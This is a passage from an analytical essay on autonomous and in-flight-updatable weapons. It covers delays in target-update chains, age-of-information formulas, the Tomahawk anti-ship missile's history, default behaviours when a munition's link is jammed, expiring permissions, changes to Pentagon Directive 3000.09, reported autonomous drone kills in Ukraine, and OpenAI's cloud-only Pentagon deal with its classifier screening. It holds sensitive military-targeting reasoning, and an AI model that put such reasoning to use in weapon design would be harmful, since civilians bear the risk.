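| Fusion: staff combine the sighting with other reports | 53 | Incompatible formats, security rules | One column appears as two, or two as one |
| Decision: an officer or a program approves an exclusion | 57 | The officer is busy or lacks authority | The decision rests on an old picture |
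| Formatting: staff turn the decision into a message | 58 | Retyping | A missing or mistyped field |
| Relay: a radio or satellite link carries the message | 59 | Waiting for a free channel | The message gets lost |
| Receipt: the munition checks and applies the update | 60 | Checks that the message is genuine and complete | The munition stores the update but does not act on it |
| Acknowledgement: a reply reaches headquarters | 61 | A poor return link | The reply gets lost |

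The exclusion takes effect ten minutes after the sighting, by which time the column has moved about 670 m. An instantaneous radio link would save only one of those minutes. Most of the delay comes from working out what the report means and what to do about it.

### Where delay and error enter

The US Navy met most of these problems in the 1970s, when it began sending satellite intelligence to ships so that they could attack targets beyond the horizon. Hess and Holland's *Before and After Outlaw Shark* describes the first attempt, a 1972 trial called Outlaw Hawk that sent the intelligence to an aircraft carrier. The sensor data took a long time to process, the computers used incompatible formats, and some messages never arrived. Much of what did arrive stayed in the ship's secure intelligence compartment and never reached the people running the operation. The information was useful only for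 analysing the exercise afterwards.

In the next project, Outlaw Shark, computers sorted the reports automatically and assembled them into tracks. According to Holland's *Outlaw Shark*, a headquarters in Naples copied intelligence intended for an aircraft carrier, condensed it and relayed it to a submarine, which received it as little as six minutes after detection. But Hess and Holland report that in exercises through the early 1980s delivery typically took 20 minutes or more, and that the sensors updated each contact no more than twice an hour.

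The engineers solved the secrecy problem by putting every report into a standard Navy format without a source label, so crews without special clearance could use the reports. But without the labels, neither a crew nor a program can tell whether two reports are independent or came from the same satellite.

Fusion can also make old information look new. *Tomahawk Part 2*, an article on the naval history website Naval Gazing, explains that some of the Navy's sensors reported only occasionally, and that between reports the Navy's computers updated each ship's position using its estimated course and speed. A symbol moving smoothly across a screen may therefore be based on an hour-old sighting.

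Forces now have many more sources to combine. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, takes in feeds from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors and allied intelligence, and reports that civilians submit through chatbots. A civilian's message may be the first report of a column on a road, but it may also name the wrong village. American software is more fragmented because each service is building its own command system on top of or beside Maven. A report can fail to pass from one system to another, as the analyst's note about the Minab school did.

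Acknowledgement of updates is easy to neglect because a weapon can work without it, but the Navy's submarine messages show its value. A computer on shore broadcast them on a fixed schedule, usually every two hours, so a message written at a random moment would wait an hour on average. A newer system let a submarine query the computer by satellite. The computer sent all the messages waiting for that submarine and recorded the time of the query, so headquarters knew exactly how current the submarine's information was.

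A munition could do the same by reporting which version of its orders it is following. Confirming receipt is not enough, because an update can arrive without taking effect, as in the first Golden Horde test. When no acknowledgement comes, headquarters can't tell whether the munition missed the update or only the reply was lost. It should send the update again under the same number, so that the munition does not treat the repeat as a new order. If there is still no answer, headquarters has to rely on the munition's default behaviour.

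### Updating the weapon or its operator

Headquarters can send an update directly to the weapon's software or to an operator, who then redirects the weapon or calls it off. The direct route avoids the delay while an operator reacts, and it still works when one person supervises many weapons. But the software will apply a wrong update as quickly as a correct one, whereas an operator may notice an error, such as a new exclusion zone placed in the wrong valley.

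An operator can help only if they are watching, understand what the weapon is about to do, and act in time. A missile flying at 800 km an hour covers 2.2 km in the ten seconds a person might need to spot a problem and send an abort command. Human control also takes a lot of staff. CSIS counts three to six people for a typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who approves the attack.

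Restrictive updates, which narrow what a weapon may attack, could go to the weapon and its operator at the same time. Permissive updates, which widen what it may attack, could go only to the operator, who would have to approve them. As with conflicting orders, delaying a permission is safer than delaying a restriction.

Several weapons in service can receive updates in flight. Tomahawk Block IV, the current American land-attack cruise missile, has a two-way satellite link. Operators can send the missile to another target, have it loiter where targets may appear, and check its condition, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. StormBreaker, an American glide bomb built to hit moving vehicles, can receive a target's new position, a different target or an order to abort. The Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, sends video to an operator, who can break off its dive and return it to loitering.

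These updates change where the weapon goes or whether it strikes, but they don't improve the information behind the decision. If staff redirect a Tomahawk with 20 minutes left to fly, they have less than 20 minutes to compare the new target with the no-strike list, look for civilians nearby and weigh the expected harm. An abort also requires a safe place for the weapon to come down, and a glide bomb can't go far to reach one because it has no engine.

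Updates also still pass through a long chain before they reach the weapon. Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops* describes early tests in which a unit tracking a target sent the missile rapid updates. These went through fleet headquarters under standard procedure, but arrived fast enough for the missile to hit moving targets in some circumstances.

The Pentagon declined to field the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could search about 160 square km, somewhat more than the square in the invented case. LOCAAS did well in tests, but Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from CNAS, another Washington think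 tank. The paper says a data link could have solved the problem but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

### Models in the cloud and on board

The software that interprets sensor data or orders can run on the weapon's own computer (the edge) or in a distant data centre (the cloud). Software on the weapon keeps working when the communications link fails, but it has to fit on a small computer and receives no new intelligence until the link is restored.

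A cloud model can be much larger than one on the weapon and can draw on the latest intelligence. However, the sensor data has to reach the data centre and the answer has to come back before the situation changes. If the link drops, a weapon that depends on a cloud model to choose its targets can't choose any.

OpenAI has based a public commitment on this difference. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a "cloud-only" deployment for the Pentagon, with no models on edge devices. One of OpenAI's red lines bars the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The company argues that the agreement could not lead to its models powering fully autonomous weapons, because that "would require edge deployment".

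This argument is good for a munition that has to select targets without a connection, but weaker for a connected one. According to Transformer, citing reporting in The Atlantic, Anthropic rejects the sharp distinction between cloud and edge because mesh networks can connect drones to cloud data centres and armed forces will want to keep them connected. In the chain above, a cloud model could also fuse the reports, recommend the target and write the message without running on the weapon. CSIS argues that software which selects targets and directs weapons against them without further human intervention should itself count as an autonomous weapon system, wherever it runs.

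The contract also prohibits less than the red line does. Under it, the AI system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties made it, so relaxing the directive later would not weaken the contract's limits. But the contract doesn't exclude uses that the 2023 directive already permitted.

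Hosting the model in the cloud gives OpenAI some control that it would lose if the munition carried a copy. The company can run and update classifiers, programs that screen how people use the model, and it says that its cleared staff will be involved. But a source interviewed by The Verge and cited by Transformer said that classifiers could not confirm that a person had reviewed a decision to attack before the strike. Somebody would have to check that after the model answers and before the weapon is used.

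### How quickly information goes out of date

Engineers who study networks call the measure of staleness the age of information. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define it as

Δ(t) = t − u(t)

where t is the present time and u(t) is the time stamp on the newest report the receiver holds. As with the database record in Minab, the stamp must show when the report was true at its source, so a position from minute 50 that headquarters sends again at minute 70 is already 20 minutes old. The clocks must agree as well, or the calculation will be wrong even with honest stamps.

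The munition's information gets older until a newer report arrives. Suppose the unit reports the column's position every 10 minutes and each report takes 10 minutes to reach the munition. The information is then 10 minutes old when a report arrives and 20 minutes old just before the next. Since the munition might strike at any point in the cycle, the exclusion zone needs a margin for 20 minutes of walking, or about 1.3 km. A margin based only on the 10-minute delivery time would be half as wide as needed.

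The next table shows how quickly a report of a vehicle's position and a check for civilians can go out of date. The inputs are illustrative. The vehicle can travel at 40 km an hour in any direction, and groups of civilians enter the danger area at random, twice an hour on average. The vehicle could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the age of the report. The chance that at least one new group has arrived since the last check is 1 − e^(−at), where a is the average number of arrivals an hour and t is the number of hours since that check.

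| Age of the last report | Farthest the vehicle could have gone | Area it could be in | Chance of a new civilian arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 4 km | 50 square km | 18% |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 square km | 39% |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 square km | 63% |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,027 square km | 86% |

Doubling the age quadruples the area. After about eight and a half minutes, the circle is as large as the 100 square km search area of the munition in the invented case. These areas are upper limits. A vehicle that stays on one road for 15 minutes must be somewhere along a 20 km stretch of it, and an air-defence vehicle may not move for hours.

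The civilian arrivals are the more serious problem for a searching munition, because its sensor may find a vehicle that has moved but miss people who have arrived. A commander who accepts at most a 10% chance of an unseen arrival needs a new look at the danger area about every three minutes. Even that interval assumes that people arrive at a steady average rate. Families often flee together, and the average rate from a quiet week does not predict arrivals in the hour after shelling begins.

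Aging also matters more for some facts than for others. Yates and colleagues account for this with penalty functions that can rise slowly, rise quickly or jump as information gets older. A day-old record of a ceasefire line may still be right, but it becomes wrong as soon as the parties move the line. It would make sense to give each kind of fact its own maximum age instead of one limit for the munition's entire record.

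### When more reports make the picture older

Sending reports more often may not keep information current. Yates and colleagues explain that if reports come in faster than the system can comfortably handle them, they form a backlog and go stale before the receiver gets them.

An earlier paper, *The Age of Information* (2016), gives the average age for a very simple case. One person or computer handles messages one at a time, in the order in which they arrive:

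Δ = (1/μ)(1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1−ρ))

Here Δ is the average age, and μ (mu) is the average number of messages the handler can process per minute. The load, ρ (rho), is the arrival rate, λ (lambda), divided by μ. The formula assumes that messages arrive at random and take a random time to handle. It works only when ρ is below 1, because otherwise the queue never reaches a steady average length.

Multiplying by 1/μ turns the 1 in the brackets into the average handling time and the 1/ρ into the average gap between messages. The last term reflects waiting in the queue and grows very quickly as the load approaches 100%.

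Suppose an officer handles one message a minute on average. The last column of the table is for a different procedure, in which each new report replaces any older one, even one the officer has already started on.

| Load | Reports an hour | Average time from sending to delivery | Average age, in order of arrival | Average age, newest replaces older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 1.1 minutes | 11.0 minutes | 11.0 minutes |
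| 53% | 32 | 2.1 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 90% | 54 | 10.0 minutes | 10.2 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

At 10% load, the officer passes on each report in about a minute, but reports are so rare that the picture is still 11 minutes old on average. At 90% load, there are nine times as many reports, but each waits so long in the queue that the picture is almost as old. The average age is lowest at a load of about 53%, when the officer is idle nearly half the time. A headquarters that tried to keep its staff fully busy, or measured only delivery times, would miss this point.

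Letting each new report replace the last works well for position reports on the same column, but it is dangerous for orders, as the ceasefire example shows. Position reports and orders need separate queues, or at least a rule that only a newer report on the same subject can replace an older one.

The problem gets worse when many subjects share a queue. The paper's equations give the information about each subject an average age of at least 1/μ + 1/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the rate of messages about that subject. If the officer works at 53% load, the best load for a single subject, and the reports are divided equally among ten civilian columns, a report on each column arrives only about every 19 minutes. The information about each column is then at least 20 minutes old on average.

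Faster processing keeps information more current, however many reports arrive. If software doubles the number of messages the officer can process, the average age of the information halves even if the number of reports also doubles. This is a strong case for automating routine work such as converting formats. But if the slow step is a person weighing expected civilian harm, automating it removes that person's judgement.

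These figures are not a forecast for any actual headquarters, because a real chain has several queues and reports often come at regular intervals rather than at random. But there, too, the picture gets older with either too few reports or too many.

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

In the early 1980s the US Navy deployed the Tomahawk anti-ship missile (TASM), which searched for its target, and it withdrew the missile in the 1990s. The TASM could attack a ship about 250 nautical miles (460 km) away, far beyond the range of the launching ship's sensors. An article from the Naval Submarine League suggests that without targeting information from elsewhere, the missile was usable only at ranges under 50 miles.

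The TASM had no link to its launcher. If the target ship was not at the expected location, the missile used radar to search the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch, according to CNAS, which classes the TASM as an autonomous weapon. Holland reports that in a December 1976 test, a TASM flew 175 nautical miles towards the target and another 173 in a search pattern before finding it.

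A rough calculation shows how much the delays mattered. A missile flying at 800 km an hour needs about 35 minutes to cover 460 km, and a warship moving at 55 km an hour (30 knots) can travel 32 km in that time. If the report of the ship's position was already 20 minutes old at launch, the ship can be 50 km from that position, and the area to search is two and a half times as large as it would be with a current report. If the report was 80 minutes old, the area is 11 times as large.

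The U.S. Naval Institute gives two reasons for the missile's short life: the fleet could not yet identify and target ships at such distances, and a fast ship could move a long way during a subsonic missile's flight. *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, supports the first reason. It found that the Navy's ability to target ships beyond the horizon was "seriously limited", and that identification was especially weak. It also criticized the Navy for testing this ability in a structured environment without specific criteria for success.

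Other ships near the target made the problem harder because they might draw the missile away, and according to Hess and Holland, the sensors did not report all of them. Naval Gazing describes a simulation from the 1980s in which only 17 of 139 missiles (12%) hit the intended ship, while the Navy's goal was 90%. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ones, and the remaining 61 presumably hit nothing.

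About one hit in ten was on a neutral ship. The article does not say how many neutral ships were in the simulated area, so we can't use this figure to predict what would have happened in a busy shipping lane or an empty ocean. Many people would count hitting a different enemy warship as a success, but hitting the eight neutral ships was clearly a failure.

An accident with another missile showed that the danger to neutral ships was real. In December 1988, an American jet on exercise near Hawaii fired an unarmed Harpoon, a shorter-range anti-ship missile, at a target ship. The missile homed in on an Indian freighter, the Jagvivek, and killed a crewman. The Navy said the freighter was in restricted waters, but its captain said he had followed the course the missile range gave him and that, 40 minutes before the impact, the range had told him he was clear (Los Angeles Times, *Freighter in Restricted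 Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says*, 1988).

At its reported speed and range, the Harpoon can't have flown for more than about six minutes, so neither ship could have gone far in that time. More likely, the people in charge of the shot did not know where the freighter was when the jet fired. A TASM could fly for six times as long, which would have given a merchant ship much more time to enter the search area unnoticed.

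From the late 1980s, the Navy fixed much of the feed with a new satellite system that broadcast the positions of friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown ships within seconds of detection. But this improved only the information a ship had at launch, and a TASM in flight still could not receive any data. The Soviet navy used aircraft to find targets and send updates to its missiles after launch, but American submarine doctrine ruled that out, according to Naval Gazing.

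Hess and Holland write that by the time the Navy had fitted all the new receivers, the Soviet surface fleet had greatly reduced its distant deployments and most Tomahawks had become land-attack missiles. The case for the TASM had been weak from the start. GAO noted in 1981 that nobody had officially approved the need for the missile's mission, that the threat was relatively low, and that each TASM cost about $4.4 million, compared with $886,000 for a Harpoon.

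The TASM was withdrawn when the feed was at its best and the main enemy was disappearing, so moving targets and neutral shipping explain the doubts about the missile in the early 1980s better than they explain its withdrawal. CNAS says the missile never saw combat, but that is weak evidence that commanders distrusted it, because it was designed for a war with the Soviet fleet that never took place.

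The Navy has since returned to anti-ship Tomahawks with the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, which has a new seeker for finding ships. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2026) tentatively identifies one in an image from 28 February 2026, the first day of the attack on Iran. The new missile is based on Block IV, so unlike the TASM, it should be able to receive a ship's latest position in flight, or an order not to attack that ship.

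## What should the weapon do when contact is lost?

Once its data link fails, a missile that can take orders in flight receives no more updates than the old TASM did. It then follows the default behaviour chosen before launch. CSIS calls the "tether" to a human operator the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut it, and most of these systems then crash or drift off course.

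A weapon's software can detect that messages have stopped, but usually not why. The cause may be an enemy jammer, a hill, or a headquarters with nothing to send. Headquarters can rule out the last cause by sending a regular signal even when nothing has changed, but the weapon's default behavior still has to be acceptable for all the others.

### Five possible defaults

| Default | Military cost | Risk to civilians | What an enemy gains by jamming |
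|---|---|---|---|
| Abort or self-destruct | Loses the munition and the mission | Low, if there is a safe place to come down | A great deal, since each long break removes a munition |
| Return | Loses the mission but may save the weapon | Low | Nearly as much |
| Wait for contact | Uses fuel, and the target may leave | Low while it waits | A delay, or the whole mission if the fuel runs out first |
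| Continue only against approved targets | Gives up every target nobody had approved | Moderate, since people may have arrived after the approval | Protection for targets not yet approved |
| Continue searching within preset limits | Little | Highest, and it grows with time | Little protection, and it blocks recalls and new exclusions |

Suppose the link to the munition over the 10 km square fails at minute 44, just before headquarters sends the ceasefire version of the ROE.

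If the munition aborts, it flies to an empty spot and destroys itself. It harms nobody in the column and doesn't break the ceasefire, but every air-defence vehicle in the south survives to threaten the friendly aircraft later that day. An enemy who learns of this default can defeat all such munitions with a jammer. A force that keeps losing them this way may go back to artillery and other weapons that nobody can recall, so aborting, which looks safest for a single munition, could leave civilians worse off over a whole campaign.

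Returning to base makes sense for a reusable aircraft, but many loitering munitions can't land. A weapon that can land still has to get past its own side's air defences without a working link to identify itself. Friendly air defences killed the Tornado's crew on a routine flight home.

Waiting works well for short breaks in contact. The munition circles over empty ground outside the square, and a three-minute interruption uses three minutes of fuel. But waiting is incomplete as a default, because the munition will eventually run low on fuel and have to do something else.

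The fourth default needs an approved target, and this munition has only a target type. Unless an operator has picked out a particular vehicle, the munition has nothing to attack and might as well wait. Even if an operator had approved a vehicle in the north at minute 43, a strike eight minutes later would break the ceasefire. Prior approval keeps a weapon from mistaking a new object for a target, but it doesn't account for new orders or for people who walk up to the vehicle after the operator last looked.

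Continuing to search keeps the most military value but leaves the munition able to attack for 70 minutes after the ceasefire begins. *Autonomy on the Battlefield*, a Cipher Brief column for defence buyers and investors, uses "identify and destroy targets" in a defined area as an example of an order for intense fighting where no civilians are present. By that standard, continuing to search is not a suitable default for this square.

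This default also changes the enemy's incentives. Jamming would no longer save the enemy's vehicles, and it would block the messages that protect its own civilians, so an enemy that cares about them would have a reason not to jam. This incentive is weak, because the enemy will rarely know how a particular munition behaves without a link, and will want to jam anyway to stop all the other drones that depend on one. If the enemy doesn't care about its civilians, they bear all the risk of relying on this incentive.

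For the munition over farmland, the best of these options is probably to wait outside the square for as long as fuel allows, then come down at a safe site. For a 20-minute search of open sea, carrying on would be reasonable. Commanders should therefore be able to set the default for each mission, within the limits set by the weapon's legal review.

### Permission that expires

Time-limited authority is permission to attack that lapses at a set time unless headquarters renews it. The weapon can therefore keep attacking through a short loss of contact, but not a long one.

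Suppose that events which should withdraw permission, such as a ceasefire or the arrival of civilians, occur at random and on average once in ten hours. The chance that at least one has occurred during a silence of t hours is

1 − e^(−t/10)

After 90 minutes without contact, about one in seven munitions (14%) would be acting on permission that somebody had withdrawn or should have withdrawn. If permission lapses 15 minutes after its last renewal, the chance of this is at most 2.5%, because no munition can attack on older permission.

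The drawback is that the munition aborts its mission whenever a break in contact lasts longer than 15 minutes. How often that happens depends on how long breaks last. The last column below assumes that their lengths vary randomly, with an average of 20 minutes, and that a renewal arrived just before the link failed.

| Permission lapses after | Highest chance that it should have been withdrawn | Share of breaks that end the mission |
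|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.8% | 78% |
| 15 minutes | 2.5% | 47% |
| 30 minutes | 4.9% | 22% |
| 60 minutes | 9.5% | 5% |
| 90 minutes | 14% | 1% |

Doubling the limit from 15 to 30 minutes doubles the risk and halves the number of abandoned missions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the target and who might be nearby, so no single limit suits every mission. Over open sea, where permission might be withdrawn once in 100 hours, a commander could set a limit of two and a half hours for the same 2.5% risk. During ceasefire talks, when permission might change every hour, a 15-minute limit would carry a 22% risk, and the commander would have to shorten it to 90 seconds to keep the risk at 2.5%.

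The calculation probably makes the munition look better than it is, because it treats withdrawals as unrelated to broken links. Heavy fighting tends to bring both jamming, which breaks links, and fleeing families, whose presence is a reason for withdrawal.

It also assumes that a person or program compares the permission with current orders and reports before each renewal. If a computer at headquarters renews permission every few minutes without this check, a renewal shows only that the link works. Even with the check, the reports behind a renewal may take ten minutes to arrive, as the sighting of the column did. Near the end of a munition's 15 minutes, its permission is then based on information 25 minutes old, and the risk is about 4%.

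Expiry shortens the period in which an old permission can do harm but does not eliminate it. In the invented case, a renewal at minute 44 would let the munition attack until minute 59. It could then attack during nine minutes of the ceasefire instead of 70, but it would still destroy the vehicle it finds in the north at minute 55 unless the time limit was much shorter.

All of this has to be settled before launch. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* summarises an argument by the retired American general David Petraeus and his co-author Isaac Flanagan. They say commanders will have to shift from controlling systems in battle to programming them beforehand with boundaries, time limits, target criteria and conditions for aborting. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Oktenli wants an "enforcement layer" in the system to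 restrict what the machine may do. A buyer could require such a layer, testers could try it out, and investigators could read its records afterwards. An expiry time is about the simplest restriction it could include, since it needs only a reliable clock.

### What became of the American rule of 2012

The first version of Directive 3000.09 covered lost contact for semi-autonomous weapons on, or integrated with, unmanned platforms. The Department of Defense required designers to make sure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the weapon would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. This is the fourth default in the table, and a designer was free to choose a stricter one.

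The rule did not cover autonomous weapons, so it would not have applied to the munition in the invented case. It also did not cover a semi-autonomous missile on a crewed jet. It seems to have allowed exceptions, because the same directive let three senior officials approve weapons outside this policy, once before formal development and again before fielding.

The 2023 text has no such sentence anywhere, from the policy section to the glossary. Three other provisions from the Department of Defense do part of its work:

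- A semi-autonomous weapon escapes senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed has such a mode, so senior officials would have to approve it.
- A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the commander's intentions must end it or get more input from an operator. A weapon that is cut off can't get input, so it would have to stop. But lost contact alone doesn't trigger this duty. If the commander meant the weapon to carry on without a link, it may.
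- The definition of "failure" now lists degraded communications and jamming, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The definition adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

The current directive drops the 2012 rule, though a semi-autonomous weapon that would break it still needs senior approval. The old directive also sent exceptions to senior officials, so the change may matter less in practice than it appears to. But the Pentagon no longer has a plain requirement that a tester could check by cutting the link and watching what the weapon did. A weapon that picked a new target because of a software fault would have violated that requirement. Under the current directive, this would count as a failure, and designers must reduce the probability of such failures to an acceptable level.

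Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. He does not mention the deleted sentence, but this need would explain why a rule that restrained weapons under jamming had lost its appeal by 2023.

### What jamming has changed in Ukraine

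Most drones in Ukraine still need a person to choose the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that both armies have used machine vision at scale only for the last stage of an attack, when the drone locks on to a target the operator has already chosen. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes systems he examined earlier in 2026 in which a person also chose the target, and the drone could then navigate under jamming and complete the strike. This is the fourth default, and it is at its safest here because little can change in the final stage of a flight.

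Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) goes further, reporting that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. The accounts are consistent if that ability exists but armies have so far used it mostly in trials. CSIS judged in 2026 that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy on a drone, and that Russia had come closest with its V2U. To meet that standard, a drone given only a goal would have to plan its route, find a target and decide how to strike, but a much simpler machine can meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

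Jamming affects navigation as well as control. Russia's V2U drone navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, and Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia adopted this method because electronic warfare had disrupted satellite navigation, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

A shortage of personnel, as well as jamming, adds to the pressure for autonomy. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, and that front-line units have only 50 to 60% of their authorised strength. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, wanted to take operators off the battlefield and eventually make drones fully autonomous. Better links would solve only part of the problem, because the army would still have to find and train remote operators.

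### The reported test near Bakhmut

The story of a fully autonomous attack near Bakhmut comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who told it to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The magazine published it on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

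He said that about two years earlier, Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a "Terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." Human-piloted drones later flew over the area, and the people reviewing the results counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

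Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially has no weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, although other officials at the same event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

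Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he has a reason to make them sound deadly, but he was also describing something his own government forbids. A bigger weakness in his account is that nobody watched the attack. The later flight could show that soldiers were dead but not what had killed them, and plenty of other weapons were in use on that part of the front. The test may well have happened as he described it, but the only public evidence is his account.

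Repetition has made the claim look better established. The day after the magazine's story, OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, called the incident the first "confirmed" case of AI systems killing people in combat. By November, the legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, was citing the deaths of at least two soldiers as fact. Both accounts appear to rest on the same interview.

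The claim to be first is even more doubtful. The disputed Kargu-2 attack in Libya would have come four years earlier. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker also claimed that its drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale, but nobody had independently verified that claim when CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) appeared.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI had guided the drone without any human control. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators.

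The deaths are not in serious doubt, and the evidence that the drone was autonomous is good but less complete. Meduza reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and that the wrecks had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas alone prove little, because such a drone could be following a programmed route.

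The stronger evidence came from the small Nvidia computers inside the drones. One was unencrypted, and the Ukrainian experts found terrain images on it, along with code that they said showed which kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed that the device in the newspaper's photographs was its product, but that shows only what hardware the drone carried. Reporters saw the wrecks of two drones that had failed to explode. The article does not mention the wreck of the drone that killed the three people, and no independent team has published an analysis of the code.

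Rzeczpospolita reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said the attack would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* omits that condition.

If the findings are right, operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and left it to choose the exact object to hit there, probably a propane tank. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. It's debatable whether that makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The tanks at one chosen station might count as a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous. It was autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank it recognised on the way, but the published accounts don't establish whether it would have.

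A link might not have saved the victims either. According to local services cited by Rzeczpospolita, Russia's targets in the area included petrol stations and propane tanks as well as military sites. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its military use makes it a target, so people may have made the worst decision before launch. An operator watching live video could perhaps have steered around the building or noticed people near it, but these drones had no link and could only carry on.

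Both cases also show how hard it is to find out what an isolated weapon did. Small Wars Journal warns that attacks without a link may leave investigators no operator logs or video. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies under jamming, nobody can verify what it detected or targeted, even afterwards. That is slightly too strong, since the drones in Zaporizhzhia carried revealing data. But the data survived only because some of the drones failed to explode, and it was the other side that recovered it.

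He also worries that commanders will escape blame, because after the link fails only the inputs made before launch matter for liability. Those inputs include the default. If a commander sends a munition over farmland with orders to keep searching when jammed, investigators can at least ask who chose that default and what they knew about the people living there.

### Weapons that work alone, or a tether

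American planners who want weapons that work without a communications link are mostly thinking of the Pacific. Horowitz writes that US forces are preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific "without reliable communications", which makes autonomous weapons increasingly critical. He imagines an air-to-air missile with AI targeting, used where no link works. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and it then finds its own target. Nobody can override it after launch, but Horowitz thinks the two decisions before launch supply the necessary human judgement.

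The example is persuasive partly because such a missile flies only briefly. Horowitz's other example, a robotic aircraft hunting enemy bombers, is a better test because the aircraft could stay in the air long enough for its orders to change. He does accept limits on autonomy. He thinks it works best in "cleaner" surroundings, expects ships and aircraft to be much easier targets than people, and would give an autonomous tank close oversight and a narrow mission.

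Semafor reports that British officials are also considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". This is a fair point about speed and jamming, but a British weapon wouldn't have any more information to act on just because adversaries don't keep a human in the loop.

Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, takes the other side. He calls the preference for keeping a human on the loop "more than a normative one", so his case doesn't rest on ethics alone. There are practical reasons to keep a link, since it lets a commander save a munition whose mission has lost its purpose, keep it away from friendly troops and find out what it hit. INSS's *Autonomous artificial intelligence in armed conflict*, from the National Defense University in Washington,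 adds that AI systems can't yet accurately interpret intent, and concludes that human commanders must keep the ability to intervene, redirect or terminate.

The best objection to the tether is that it may provide control in name only. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that supervision fails under realistic conditions because people trust the machine too much and have too little time, so they approve whatever it proposes. The Cipher Brief's paper on Ukraine raises a similar worry about operators who face more targets than anyone can review.

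This objection is much stronger against checking individual strikes than against recalling weapons. No operator can review every target that a hundred munitions find, but one officer can send the same ceasefire line to all the munitions. Keeping weapons in contact can therefore be worthwhile even where supervision of each attack has become a formality.

The two sides also have different amounts of contact in mind. Live video needs a strong, continuous link, while a recall or a new boundary is a short message that can be sent during a gap in the jamming. Weapons for the Pacific could combine the two approaches by operating through long periods without contact under permission that expires, and obeying any new restriction that gets through. This would not help a weapon whose link fails completely, and some missions would still fail because the permission expired.

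It is harder to decide how long a weapon may safely operate without contact. The open ocean has few civilians, which favours long time limits. But the western Pacific also has busy shipping lanes, and in the Navy's simulation of the TASM about one hit in ten was on a neutral ship. A war there would probably be between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, so political leaders would badly want to be able to stop attacks at short notice. It is also the theatre where their orders are least likely to get through.

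### Weapons that cannot learn of a ceasefire

Writers on escalation mostly worry about speed. Petraeus and Flanagan warn, according to Hvylya, that if one side's autonomous weapons attack at machine speed, the other side's autonomous defences may respond in kind. Small Wars Journal compares the result to a "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that trading software causes before people can react.

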